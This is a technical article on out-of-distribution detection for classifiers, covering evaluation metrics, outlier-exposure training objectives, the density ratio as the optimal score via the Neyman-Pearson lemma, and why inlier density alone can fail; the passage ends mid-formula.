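# Optimal scores for out-of-distribution detection and what outlier-exposure training estimates

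## Detecting inputs that do not come from the training distribution

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, trained on labelled examples to assign each input to one of K known classes. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of these classes. For example, a network that sorts photographs of apple leaves by disease may receive a photograph of a flower or a parked car, and without a detector it will still assign the photograph to a disease. A detector runs alongside the classifier and rejects such inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can handle them.

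The classifier's training inputs come from the in-distribution, p_in(x), and a draw from it is an inlier. The inputs that the detector should reject come from an outlier distribution, p_out(x), and a draw from it is an outlier. Engineers usually have plenty of inliers but little idea of which outliers will turn up, so many of them train with auxiliary outliers, a sample that stands in for the unknown ones. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of text, where the stand-in may be C4, a large collection of web pages. It also notes that a stand-in can be hard to get, as when a factory can record hours of sound from healthy machines but defects are too rare to supply a varied sample. The auxiliary outliers, or training outliers, may not resemble the test outliers, which are the ones the detector has to work on, so it helps to give the two separate names.

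The classifier already produces something that looks like a measure of doubt. For each input it computes K numbers z_1, …, z_K, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

A common baseline treats a high maximum softmax probability as a sign that the input is familiar. But the probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

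Most experiments on the problem use small images, and four collections recur:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 × 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as automobiles and trucks.
- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10, though some come close (pickup trucks, for instance).
- SVHN contains 32 × 32 colour images of house numbers, labelled with the ten digits.
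- OpenImages is a varied collection with about nine million training photographs, which researchers shrink to 32 × 32 pixels when they want auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR sets.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the baseline barely separates two images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a largest class probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an SVHN image of a house number.

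### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

Almost every detector computes a score s(x), with higher scores indicating that x is more in-distribution, and accepts x when s(x) is at least some threshold τ. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to choose τ, which is to set it so that a large proportion of inliers are accepted. This requires only inliers, so an engineer can do it before seeing any test outliers.

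Two metrics dominate the comparisons. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random inlier scores above a random outlier, with ties counted one half:

AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ · P(s(x) = s(x′)), for x drawn from p_in and x′ from p_out.

A perfect detector reaches 1 and a coin toss 0.5. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of inliers. Lower is better. Suppose a detector gives ten inputs these scores:

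| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five inliers | 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Five outliers | 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 |

There are 25 inlier-outlier pairs. The three highest-scoring inliers outscore all five outliers, which gives 15 wins. The inlier at 0.70 outscores four outliers, which adds 4. The inlier at 0.40 outscores two and ties with one, which adds 2.5 because a tie counts as half. AUROC is 21.5/25 = 0.86. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of five inliers means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.40. Three of the five outliers score at least 0.40, so FPR95 is 60%.

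A change in one inlier's score can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC, because FPR95 depends heavily on the few inliers that look least typical, while AUROC averages over all of them. If the lowest-scoring inlier had scored 0.65 instead of 0.40, AUROC would rise from 0.86 to 0.92 and FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. Neither metric depends on how common outliers are, because each treats inliers and outliers separately.

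*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) describes a network that classified apple leaves well but could not detect cars or flowers as outliers. Shah fine-tuned the network on five leaf categories, and it reached 93% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes). With the largest softmax probability as the score for familiarity, its AUROC was 0.482 against photographs of cars and 0.415 against flowers, so a random flower was more likely than not to score higher than a random apple leaf.

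Published FPR95 values need some care because authors differ on which group they count as "positive". Liu and colleagues count inliers as positive, which gives the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the ten scores in the table, the detector has to reject everything up to 0.85 to catch all the outliers. This also rejects two of the five inliers, so FPR95 is 40% under this convention, compared with 60% under Liu and colleagues' convention. AUROC is the same under both.

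### When two scores amount to the same detector

Both metrics use only the order of the scores, so methods with different formulas can still perform identically on them. For example, squaring every score in the table changes the values but leaves AUROC at 0.86. Two scores s and u are ranking-equivalent if they order all inputs identically, ties included. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that s and u have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions p_in and p_out exactly when s(x) = φ(u(x)) for some strictly increasing function φ.

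For one direction, suppose φ is strictly increasing. Then s(a) > s(b) exactly when u(a) > u(b), and s(a) = s(b) exactly when u(a) = u(b). AUROC is an average over such comparisons, so s and u have the same AUROC.

For the other direction, suppose that the two AUROCs agree for every pair of distributions. For any two inputs a and b, let p_in put all its mass on a and p_out all its mass on b. The AUROC of s is then 1 if s(a) > s(b), one half if they tie, and 0 if s(a) < s(b). The same holds for u. Since the AUROCs agree, s and u must order a and b in the same way. Define φ by φ(u(x)) = s(x). This φ is well defined because two inputs with the same u also have the same s, and it is strictly increasing because a larger u always comes with a larger s.

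The two detectors then also have the same FPR95. If one sets its threshold at the score τ of some input, the other accepts exactly the same inputs with its threshold at φ(τ). Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the false positive rates are equal at any true positive rate, not only 95%.

The function relating the two scores must be strictly increasing, because ties can change AUROC. For example, replacing each score in the table with 1 if it is at least 0.5 and with 0 otherwise never reverses the order of two inputs, but it creates many ties, and AUROC drops from 0.86 to 0.70. Two scores that are not ranking-equivalent can still perform equally on a particular benchmark, though not on every pair of distributions, so equal benchmark results do not establish that two methods are the same. The theorem is most useful for showing that scores with different formulas, such as the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x)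 and the output of an ideal in-versus-out discriminator, must perform identically because they rank inputs the same way.

### What cross-entropy training aims at

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. Each training example carries a target, a list of probabilities t_1, …, t_K. For an ordinary label the target is 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the classifier predicts q_1, …, q_K, its loss on the example is

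−(t_1 log q_1 + … + t_K log q_K),

which is large when the classifier gives little probability to a class that the target favours. Most of the theory of outlier training rests on one property of this loss: on any single input, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average target.

To see why, fix an input x that can occur with different targets, such as a blurred photograph that some annotators call a cat and others a dog. Write t̄_k for the average of t_k over those targets. The loss is linear in the target, so the expected loss of predicting q is −Σ t̄_k log q_k. Compare this with the expected loss of predicting t̄ itself. The excess is

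Σ t̄_k log(t̄_k / q_k) = −Σ t̄_k log(q_k / t̄_k) ≥ −Σ t̄_k (q_k / t̄_k − 1) = 1 − Σ q_k ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the classes with t̄_k > 0. The first inequality uses log v ≤ v − 1, which is an equality only at v = 1. So the excess is never negative, and it vanishes only when q = t̄.

If 70% of the annotators say cat and 30% say dog, predicting (0.7, 0.3) gives an average log loss of 0.611, using natural logarithms. Predicting (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.765, and predicting (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.693. If an objective weights some examples more heavily, the average uses the same weights. The average includes auxiliary outliers like any other examples, each with the target the method assigns to it.

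A predictor that attains this minimum at every input is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no predictor can do better, even with exact knowledge of the distributions and no limit on data or model. On ordinary labelled data, the Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given x. Real networks fall short of this because they train on finite samples and use the same weights for all inputs, so adjusting one prediction disturbs others. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that convergence to the optimum can be infinitely slow and that methods may have their own biases. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how close a trained network comes to the optimum of its objective.

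### Training on auxiliary outliers

The standard way of training a classifier on outliers goes back to *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee et al., 2017). Its confidence loss adds a penalty on outliers to the usual cross-entropy on inliers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, Σ (1/K) log((1/K)/q_k), which is zero only when every class gets probability 1/K. The divergence differs from cross-entropy with the uniform target by the constant log K, so the two have the same minimiser.

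Detection was sensitive to the choice of training outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a detector with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and SVHN as the outliers. At the threshold accepting 95% of inliers, training on SVHN raised the share of SVHN images that the detector rejected from 13.7% to 99.8%. For photographs of scenes, which were not used in training, the share fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. They attributed this to SVHN covering too little of the space of possible outliers, and used a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce artificial images, to create outliers near the edge of the in-distribution.

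Hendrycks and colleagues found a simpler remedy, which they named outlier exposure. They kept the uniform target but took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied set of web images, after removing those that also appear in the CIFAR sets. Real, diverse images worked better than generated ones, and the gains carried over to kinds of test outlier that the network had never seen. The creators of Tiny Images later withdrew it after critics pointed out offensive content, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train mainly on OpenImages.

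Four families of training objective use auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give each of the K classes probability 1/K on outliers, and scores an input by its largest class probability. An in-versus-out discriminator learns to predict the probability that an input is an inlier rather than a training outlier, and uses that probability as the score. Thulasidasan and colleagues add a class K + 1 for the auxiliary outliers and reject inputs to which the classifier gives that class high probability. Liu and colleagues use the energy −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which retains information about the size of the logits that softmax discards. In training, they penalise inliers whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another.

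One recent variant, *AOE* (2026), replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction. In another, Shen and colleagues learn one subspace for inliers and one for auxiliary outliers, then compare how well each reconstructs an input's internal features.

Early reports conflict on which objective is best. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with a reject option less competitive than ordinary ones, even with outlier exposure. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that their extra class usually outperformed outlier exposure, and Liu and colleagues reported that the energy penalty also outperformed it. These studies compare trained networks, which can perform differently for two reasons. The objectives may have optima that rank inputs differently, or they may share an optimum that one training procedure approaches more closely. The comparisons therefore leave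 open whether the four objectives would estimate different things given unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

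## The best score when the outlier distribution is known

When p_in and p_out are known exactly, no score does better at any threshold than the density ratio r(x) = p_in(x)/p_out(x), which compares how likely x is among inliers and among outliers. Therefore, no detector trained with any of the four objectives can outperform this ratio.

### A mixture of inliers and outliers

Suppose that each input is an inlier with probability p(in), and otherwise an outlier, with probability p(out) = 1 − p(in). The inputs then follow the mixture density

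p(x) = p(in) · p_in(x) + p(out) · p_out(x).

This model assumes that all outliers come from a single fixed distribution, which can be a mixture of several kinds. If 60% are flowers and 40% are cars, p_out is a 60:40 mixture, and those proportions have to stay constant. The model also assumes that inputs are drawn independently, so earlier inputs carry no information about the present one. A camera that breaks and sends an hour of black frames violates this assumption, and a detector that also used the previous frame could then outperform one that scored each frame alone. Finally, p_in and p_out must have densities with respect to a common measure, such as volume for continuous inputs or counting for discrete ones. Otherwise the two densities are in different units and their ratio is not meaningful.

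Bayes' rule gives the inlier posterior, the probability that x is an inlier:

g(x) = p(in) · p_in(x) / (p(in) · p_in(x) + p(out) · p_out(x)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(in) · p_out(x), and writing λ for the outlier weight p(out)/p(in), gives

g(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + λ).

Where p_out(x) is zero and p_in(x) is positive, r is infinite and g is 1. Where both densities are zero, both scores are undefined. The mixture never produces an input in this region, but a test outlier from another distribution could fall there, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a training outlier distribution that covers the whole input domain.

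### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A detector rejects some region of the input space. Its false-alarm rate is the share of inliers in that region, and its detection rate is the share of outliers there. Enlarging the region never lowers either rate, so detectors are best compared at the same false-alarm rate.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved this problem for statistical tests in general. In out-of-distribution detection, the hypothesis being tested is that x is an inlier, and the alternative is that x is an outlier. By their lemma, flagging x as an outlier when r(x) < c gives the highest detection rate possible at a given false-alarm rate, where c is set to produce that false-alarm rate.

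Rejecting a small region that holds a share ε of the inliers catches a share ε/r of the outliers, so each false alarm catches more outliers where r is lower. Suppose that a detector rejects a region where r = 4 and accepts another where r = 0.5, and that each holds 1% of the inliers. If it swaps them, it misses 0.25% of the outliers that it used to catch but catches another 2%, and its false-alarm rate stays the same. Such an improvement is always possible unless the detector already rejects the lowest values of r first.

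The full proof makes all the swaps at once. Let R* be the region where r(x) < c, and let R be any other region with the same false-alarm rate. Write A for the part of R* outside R, and B for the part of R outside R*. Since R* and R hold equal shares of the inliers and have the rest in common, P_in(A) = P_in(B). Inside A, p_in is less than c · p_out, and inside B it is at least c · p_out. Therefore

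c · P_out(A) ≥ P_in(A) = P_in(B) ≥ c · P_out(B).

So A holds at least as many outliers as B, and adding back the part that the two regions share shows that R* catches at least as many as R. It catches strictly more unless the regions differ only by inputs of zero probability. If many inputs share one value of r, moving the threshold past that value may skip over the desired false-alarm rate. The detector then has to reject a random fraction of the tied inputs to match the rate exactly.

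The result for AUROC follows because AUROC is an average of detection rates. If the threshold is set at the score of a random inlier, the detection rate is the chance that a random outlier scores lower. If the scores have no ties, the false-alarm rate at that threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 as the inlier varies, so AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. The curve for r is nowhere below that of any other score, so r has the largest area. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* and *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) both use this argument to prove that the posterior maximises AUROC. The density ratio also has the lowest possible FPR95, which is one minus the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

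### An example with two Gaussians

Let inliers follow the normal distribution N(0, 1) and outliers N(2, 1). The normalising constants cancel, so

log r(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 2)²/2 = 2 − 2x.

The best detector therefore rejects large values of x. Its AUROC is the probability that a random inlier x is smaller than a random outlier x′. The difference x′ − x is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). To accept 95% of inliers, the detector accepts x up to 1.645. It then also accepts Φ(1.645 − 2) ≈ 36% of outliers, which is its FPR95. More training data or a larger network could not improve these figures, because the two distributions overlap.

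Now suppose the detector uses p_in(x) alone and treats improbable inputs as outliers. The density of N(0, 1) falls with distance from zero, so this detector rejects large values of |x|. Its AUROC is the probability that |x| < |x′|, which is equivalent to (x′ − x)(x′ + x) > 0. The difference and the sum are both normal with mean 2 and variance 2. They are uncorrelated because x and x′ have equal variances, and therefore independent. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, which has probability 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855. To accept 95% of inliers, the detector must accept |x| ≤ 1.96. The share of outliers in that interval is Φ(−0.04) − Φ(−3.96), so FPR95 is 48%.

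The 12-point difference in FPR95 arises because half of each detector's false alarms fall in different regions. The density detector flags inputs below −1.96, which include 2.5% of the inliers and about 0.004% of the outliers. The ratio detector instead flags inputs between 1.645 and 1.96, which include the same share of the inliers but 12.3% of the outliers.

The density detector also depends on how the data are recorded. If the instrument stores e^(−x) instead of x, the change of variable multiplies the inlier density at each point by e^x, which moves its peak from x = 0 to x = 1. Inliers and outliers are then equally far from the peak on average, and AUROC falls to exactly 0.5. The same factor multiplies p_out, so it cancels in the ratio, whose AUROC stays at 0.921. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) illustrates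 the same problem with a transformation that reverses which of two points has the higher density.

### How common outliers are

For any fixed λ > 0, g = r/(r + λ) is strictly increasing in r, since its derivative is λ/(r + λ)². The posterior and the density ratio are therefore ranking-equivalent, however common outliers are. In the two-Gaussian example:

| x | r(x) | g(x) if 50% of inputs are outliers | g(x) if 1% are outliers |
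|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.645 |

The probabilities in the last two columns differ greatly, but they rank the four inputs in the same order. Training a discriminator on equal numbers of inliers and outliers therefore does not lower its ideal AUROC, even if outliers are rare in deployment.

Lemma 2 of Bitterwolf and colleagues states that r and g are equivalent, but the main text of their paper misprints the denominator of g as p_out(x) + λ · p_out(x). The first term should be p_in(x). The appendix has the correct formula and a proof of the lemma for it. The misprinted expression equals r(x)/(1 + λ), which also ranks inputs in the same order as r but can exceed 1, so it cannot be a probability.

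The best threshold, unlike the ranking, does depend on λ. Suppose that rejecting an inlier costs a, accepting an outlier costs b, and correct decisions cost nothing. (Costs for misclassified inliers change the problem, and with it the best score.) Rejecting x has expected cost a · g(x), and accepting it has expected cost b · (1 − g(x)). Rejection is cheaper when g(x)/(1 − g(x)) < b/a, and since the left-hand side equals r(x)/λ, the rule is to reject when

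r(x) < λ · b/a.

If missed outliers and false alarms are equally bad, and inliers and outliers are equally common, the threshold in the two-Gaussian example is r = 1, so the detector rejects x > 1 and catches 84% of outliers. If only 1% of inputs are outliers, λ is 1/99 and the detector should reject only x > 3.30. It then catches just 10% of outliers, because catching more would cause too many false alarms. If outliers are still 1% of inputs but missing one is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is again x = 1.

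Setting the threshold to accept 95% of inliers does not require knowing λ, but the probability that a rejected input is an outlier still depends on λ. In the same example, this threshold rejects 64% of outliers. If half of all inputs are outliers, 93% of the rejected inputs are outliers, but if only 1% of all inputs are, the figure falls to 11%. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases.

### The density ratio as a reference point

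Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argued that the likelihood ratio p_in/p_out is the principled score, not a patch for detectors based on p_in alone, and that using p_in alone amounts to assuming a constant p_out. In their toy example, inliers follow N(0, 1) and outliers follow N(0, ε²) with small ε. The outliers sit where the inlier density is highest, so even a perfectly learned p_in usually scores outliers above inliers. With ε = 0.1, its AUROC is (2/π) · arctan(0.1) = 0.063. The likelihood ratio increases with |x|, which reverses the ranking and gives an AUROC of 0.937.

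Several papers from 2025 and 2026 start from the same optimum, the density ratio. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) use it to ask whether out-of-distribution detection is a good test of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. They measure this part by regret, the amount by which the model's expected loss on an input exceeds that of the best possible predictor. The density ratio is optimal for both detection goals they consider, maximising the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. It also optimises AUROC and FPR95. The ratio depends only on the two input densities, whereas regret depends on the labels, the loss and the trained model, so even a perfect estimate of regret could detect outliers poorly.

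Paplhám and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression problem in which every optimal score has an exact formula. Their training data are sparse in one region, very noisy in another, and follow a rapidly oscillating curve in a third. With uniformly distributed outliers, the density ratio rejects the sparse region, while a score that minimises prediction error rejects the noisy one. When each score rejects 20% of inputs, at most 1% of the inputs rejected by at least one score are rejected by both.

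They then compared fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, so the true class probabilities can be estimated. The ranking of methods by regret correlated at only 0.18 with their ranking by detection of CIFAR-100 images, and at 0.04 with their ranking by detection of more distant image sets. Random variation in training does not explain the disagreement, since the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93. The rankings agreed more on a set of face photographs labelled with people's guesses at age, where the corresponding correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. The two tasks have different optimal scores, but how much they differ in practice depends on the data.

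*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the lemma to selective classification, in which a classifier declines to predict on inputs that it would probably get wrong. The two hypotheses are that the classifier is right about x and that it is wrong, so the optimal score is the density of correctly classified inputs divided by the density of misclassified ones. This ratio differs from r, so a score that is optimal for one task need not be optimal for the other.

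Järve and colleagues use the lemma to justify a detector based on p_in alone. They point out that this score is optimal if r depends on x only through p_in(x) and increases with it. A constant p_out satisfies this condition, but the two Gaussians do not, because x = −1 and x = 1 have the same inlier density while r is about 55 at the first and 1 at the second. Their detector estimates the density of a classifier's internal features with a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to remove noise. Its AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and 0.731 with the two swapped. The optimality result does not cover these experiments unless the outlier images happen to be uniform in the feature space.

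*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) makes a similar argument for the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by the features' covariance. It assumes that each class is Gaussian with the same covariance and that the outlier density is constant, and concludes that the score is optimal. This result is exact for a single class but only approximate for several, because the inlier density sums over all classes while the score uses only the nearest. For example, if two equally common classes in one dimension have means 0 and 2 and variance 1, the points x = −1 and x = 1 are both at distance 1 from the nearest mean, but the inlier density is nearly twice as high at x = 1, which lies between the classes.

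A more direct approach is to estimate the ratio and use it as the score. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) does this for whole images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) do it for individual pixels in driving scenes, to find unknown objects on the road. They train a discriminator, convert its output into a ratio, and note that unequal numbers of inliers and outliers only rescale the threshold. They paste objects from another dataset into the scenes because they cannot sample from the true outlier distribution. The lemma therefore guarantees optimality only against the pasted objects, and only if the ratio is estimated perfectly.

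### When p_out is only known to lie in a family

The lemma compares one p_in with one p_out. If an engineer knows only that p_out belongs to some family of distributions, the lemma gives a best detector for each member of the family, and these detectors may differ.

Sometimes the same detector is best for many outlier distributions. Neyman and Pearson consider a normal distribution with known variance and an unknown mean. For a single input with inliers from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(μ, 1), log r(x) = μ²/2 − μx. This decreases with x for every positive μ, so rejecting large x is always best for such outliers. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. Knowing how probable each μ is would not improve it. Its FPR95 still depends on μ and is 74% for μ = 1 and 9% for μ = 3, but no other detector does better in either case.

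The agreement no longer holds if μ can also be negative. Rejecting large x has an AUROC of 0.921 against N(2, 1) but 0.079 against N(−2, 1), for which the best detector rejects small x. The best detector also depends on the outliers' variance, even if their mean is certain to be 2. If their standard deviation is 1, the input x = −5 is about 160,000 times as probable under p_in as under p_out, and the detector should accept it. If their standard deviation is 2, the same input is about 290 times as probable under p_out as under p_in, and the detector should reject it.

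One way to get a single ranking is to weight the members of the family. If outliers come from N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1) equally often, their mixture is a fixed p_out, and the lemma applies again. The density ratio for this mixture is e²/cosh(2x), which falls as |x| grows, so the best detector ranks inputs exactly as p_in does. Its AUROC is 0.855 against either component, compared with 0.921 for a detector designed for that component. Neyman and Pearson suggest instead dividing p_in(x) by the largest density that any member of the family has at x. If the family contains N(μ, 1) for every μ, that largest density is the same for all x, and the result is again the ranking by p_in. They found this method intuitively reasonable but did not claim that it is best against every alternative. Weighting the family does give an optimal detector, but only for the chosen weights, and the lemma does not determine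 those weights.

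## Why there is no best score until outliers are specified

No score is best for every outlier distribution p_out, so even an engineer who knows nothing about the outliers cannot find the best score without choosing p_out. Even the inlier density p_in(x), whose formula contains no outlier term, is optimal only for certain outlier distributions, and which ones depends on the units used to record the data.

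### Every score has outliers that defeat it

No score is best against all outliers, because for any score s there are outliers against which another score has a higher AUROC. If all outliers fall where s is highest, no inlier can score above them. Ties count one half, so the AUROC of s is at most 0.5. If s has no highest value, the outliers can fall where s exceeds the scores of almost all inliers, and its AUROC is then close to zero. In both cases the density ratio has an AUROC above 0.5, as it does against any p_out that differs from p_in.

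Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result for scores that give many different inputs the same value, as a score on images normally does. For any such score, there is an outlier distribution that differs from p_in but gives the score the same distribution. The detection rate on those outliers equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which is no better than guessing.

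In their example, inliers have two independent standard normal coordinates, and the score is the inlier density. Each outlier is made by drawing an inlier and flipping the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs. The flip doesn't change the point's distance from the origin, so its density stays the same and AUROC is 0.5. However, half of the inliers have coordinates of opposite signs, and no outliers do. The density ratio uses this difference and reaches an AUROC of 0.75. In another version, each outlier is moved to the diagonal line at the same distance from the origin. The density score still has an AUROC of 0.5, although a detector that rejected only points exactly on the diagonal would make no errors.

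Such outliers may seem contrived, since they fall where inliers are common. Excluding them is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about p_out.

### Three outlier distributions and three rankings

Much less contrived outliers also require conflicting scores. Let inliers follow N(0, 1), and consider three possible outlier distributions:

| Outliers | log r(x) | Inputs to reject first |
|---|---|---|
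| Broad: mean 0, standard deviation 3 | log 3 − 4x²/9 | Far from zero |
| Narrow: mean 0, standard deviation 1/2 | 1.5x² − log 2 | Near zero |
| Shifted: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 − 3x | Large and positive |

The ranking for narrow outliers is exactly the reverse of the ranking for broad ones. The ranking for shifted outliers agrees with neither, since it puts x = −2 above x = 0 and x = 0 above x = 2, while the other two rankings treat −2 and 2 alike. The AUROC of each ranking against each kind of outlier is as follows:

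| Detector rejects | Broad | Narrow | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large \|x\| | 0.795 | 0.295 | 0.967 |
| Small \|x\| | 0.205 | 0.705 | 0.033 |
| Large x | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.983 |

Each detector is the best possible against only one kind of outlier. More inliers would not help choose between them, because p_in is already known exactly.

### What scoring by density assumes

Rejecting large |x| is the same as rejecting inputs with low inlier density, which is the optimal rule when p_out is constant. According to Järve and colleagues, Bishop assumed in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) that novel inputs are uniform over a region of the input space, so the best decision reduces to a threshold on the inlier density.

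Bitterwolf and colleagues state the same fact in terms of a discriminator. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the uniform density is 1 everywhere, so the ideal discriminator between inliers and uniform noise outputs p_in(x)/(p_in(x) + λ), which gives the same ranking as p_in(x). A uniformly random image looks like television static, and Bitterwolf and colleagues see no reason why telling photographs from static should help recognise photographs of unfamiliar objects.

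Outliers need not be exactly uniform, since r only has to increase with p_in. The broad Gaussian meets this condition because it falls more slowly than p_in as inputs become less probable under p_in. The narrow Gaussian falls faster than p_in, so the ranking reverses.

An unbounded input space has no uniform distribution. If outliers are uniform on the interval from −10 to 10, density scoring is optimal inside that interval. At x = 11, p_out is zero and r is infinite, so the optimal detector accepts the input, while a density detector rejects it. An engineer who wants to reject x = 11 is assuming that outliers can occur there too.

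### Changing the coordinates

Whether outliers are "uniform" also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose inliers have density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, and outliers are uniform on it. The density score then has an AUROC of 2/3, the mean of x among inliers. Now suppose the instrument records u = x² or v = x⁴ instead. Both maps are invertible on this interval, so u and v each contain the same information as x.

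| Recorded value | Inlier density | Outlier density | AUROC of inlier density | AUROC of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| u = x² | 1 | 1/(2√u) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| v = x⁴ | 1/(2√v) | 1/(4v^(3/4)) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The inlier density is flat in terms of u, so all inputs tie, and decreasing in terms of v, which reverses the original ranking. The ratio is 2x in every row.

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, as it did when we recorded e^(−x) instead of x in the earlier two-Gaussian example. An invertible map f stretches a small interval around x by |f′(x)| but leaves the share of inputs in it unchanged, so the factor is 1/|f′(x)|. With several coordinates, |f′(x)| becomes the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f.

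Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density can be made to produce almost any ranking. Let p_in be positive on a convex region, and let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Then there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the inlier density at each input equals s(x). Their construction leaves every coordinate unchanged except the last, x_D, which becomes

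∫ p_in(x_1, …, x_(D−1), t)/s(x_1, …, x_(D−1), t) dt, from t = 0 to x_D.

The Jacobian determinant of this map is p_in(x)/s(x), so dividing p_in(x) by it gives s(x). Requiring s to stay above a positive number doesn't rule out any continuous ranking, because a strictly increasing function can map any continuous score into the range from 1 to 2.

Fixing the distribution does not remove the problem. Some methods transform the data so that inliers follow a standard Gaussian, then treat points far from the origin as outliers. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a further invertible map can swap any two points while leaving the Gaussian unchanged. Roughly, the map makes the distribution uniform, rotates a small disc so that the two points change places, and then restores the Gaussian. The same data can therefore have two Gaussian representations in which the order of the two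 points' densities is reversed.

Ordinary changes of image format also change densities, as these maps do. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted twenty CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. They measured the change in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density, divided by the 3,072 numbers in the image. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits across the images, so it can alter their ranking. For comparison, the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in a well-known experiment is about 1.07 bits.

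### Generative models that give outliers higher densities

That experiment comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise, so it can compute a density for any image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical SVHN image had a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model showed the same reversal, although a flow trained on SVHN did give SVHN images higher densities than CIFAR-10 images.

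One explanation is that SVHN images really do lie where the CIFAR-10 density is high. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean but a smaller variance, like the narrow Gaussian. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, analyse this using an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If q is the density that the model has learned, the mean of log q on inliers minus its mean on outliers is

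KL(p_out‖q) − KL(p_in‖q) + H(p_out) − H(p_in),

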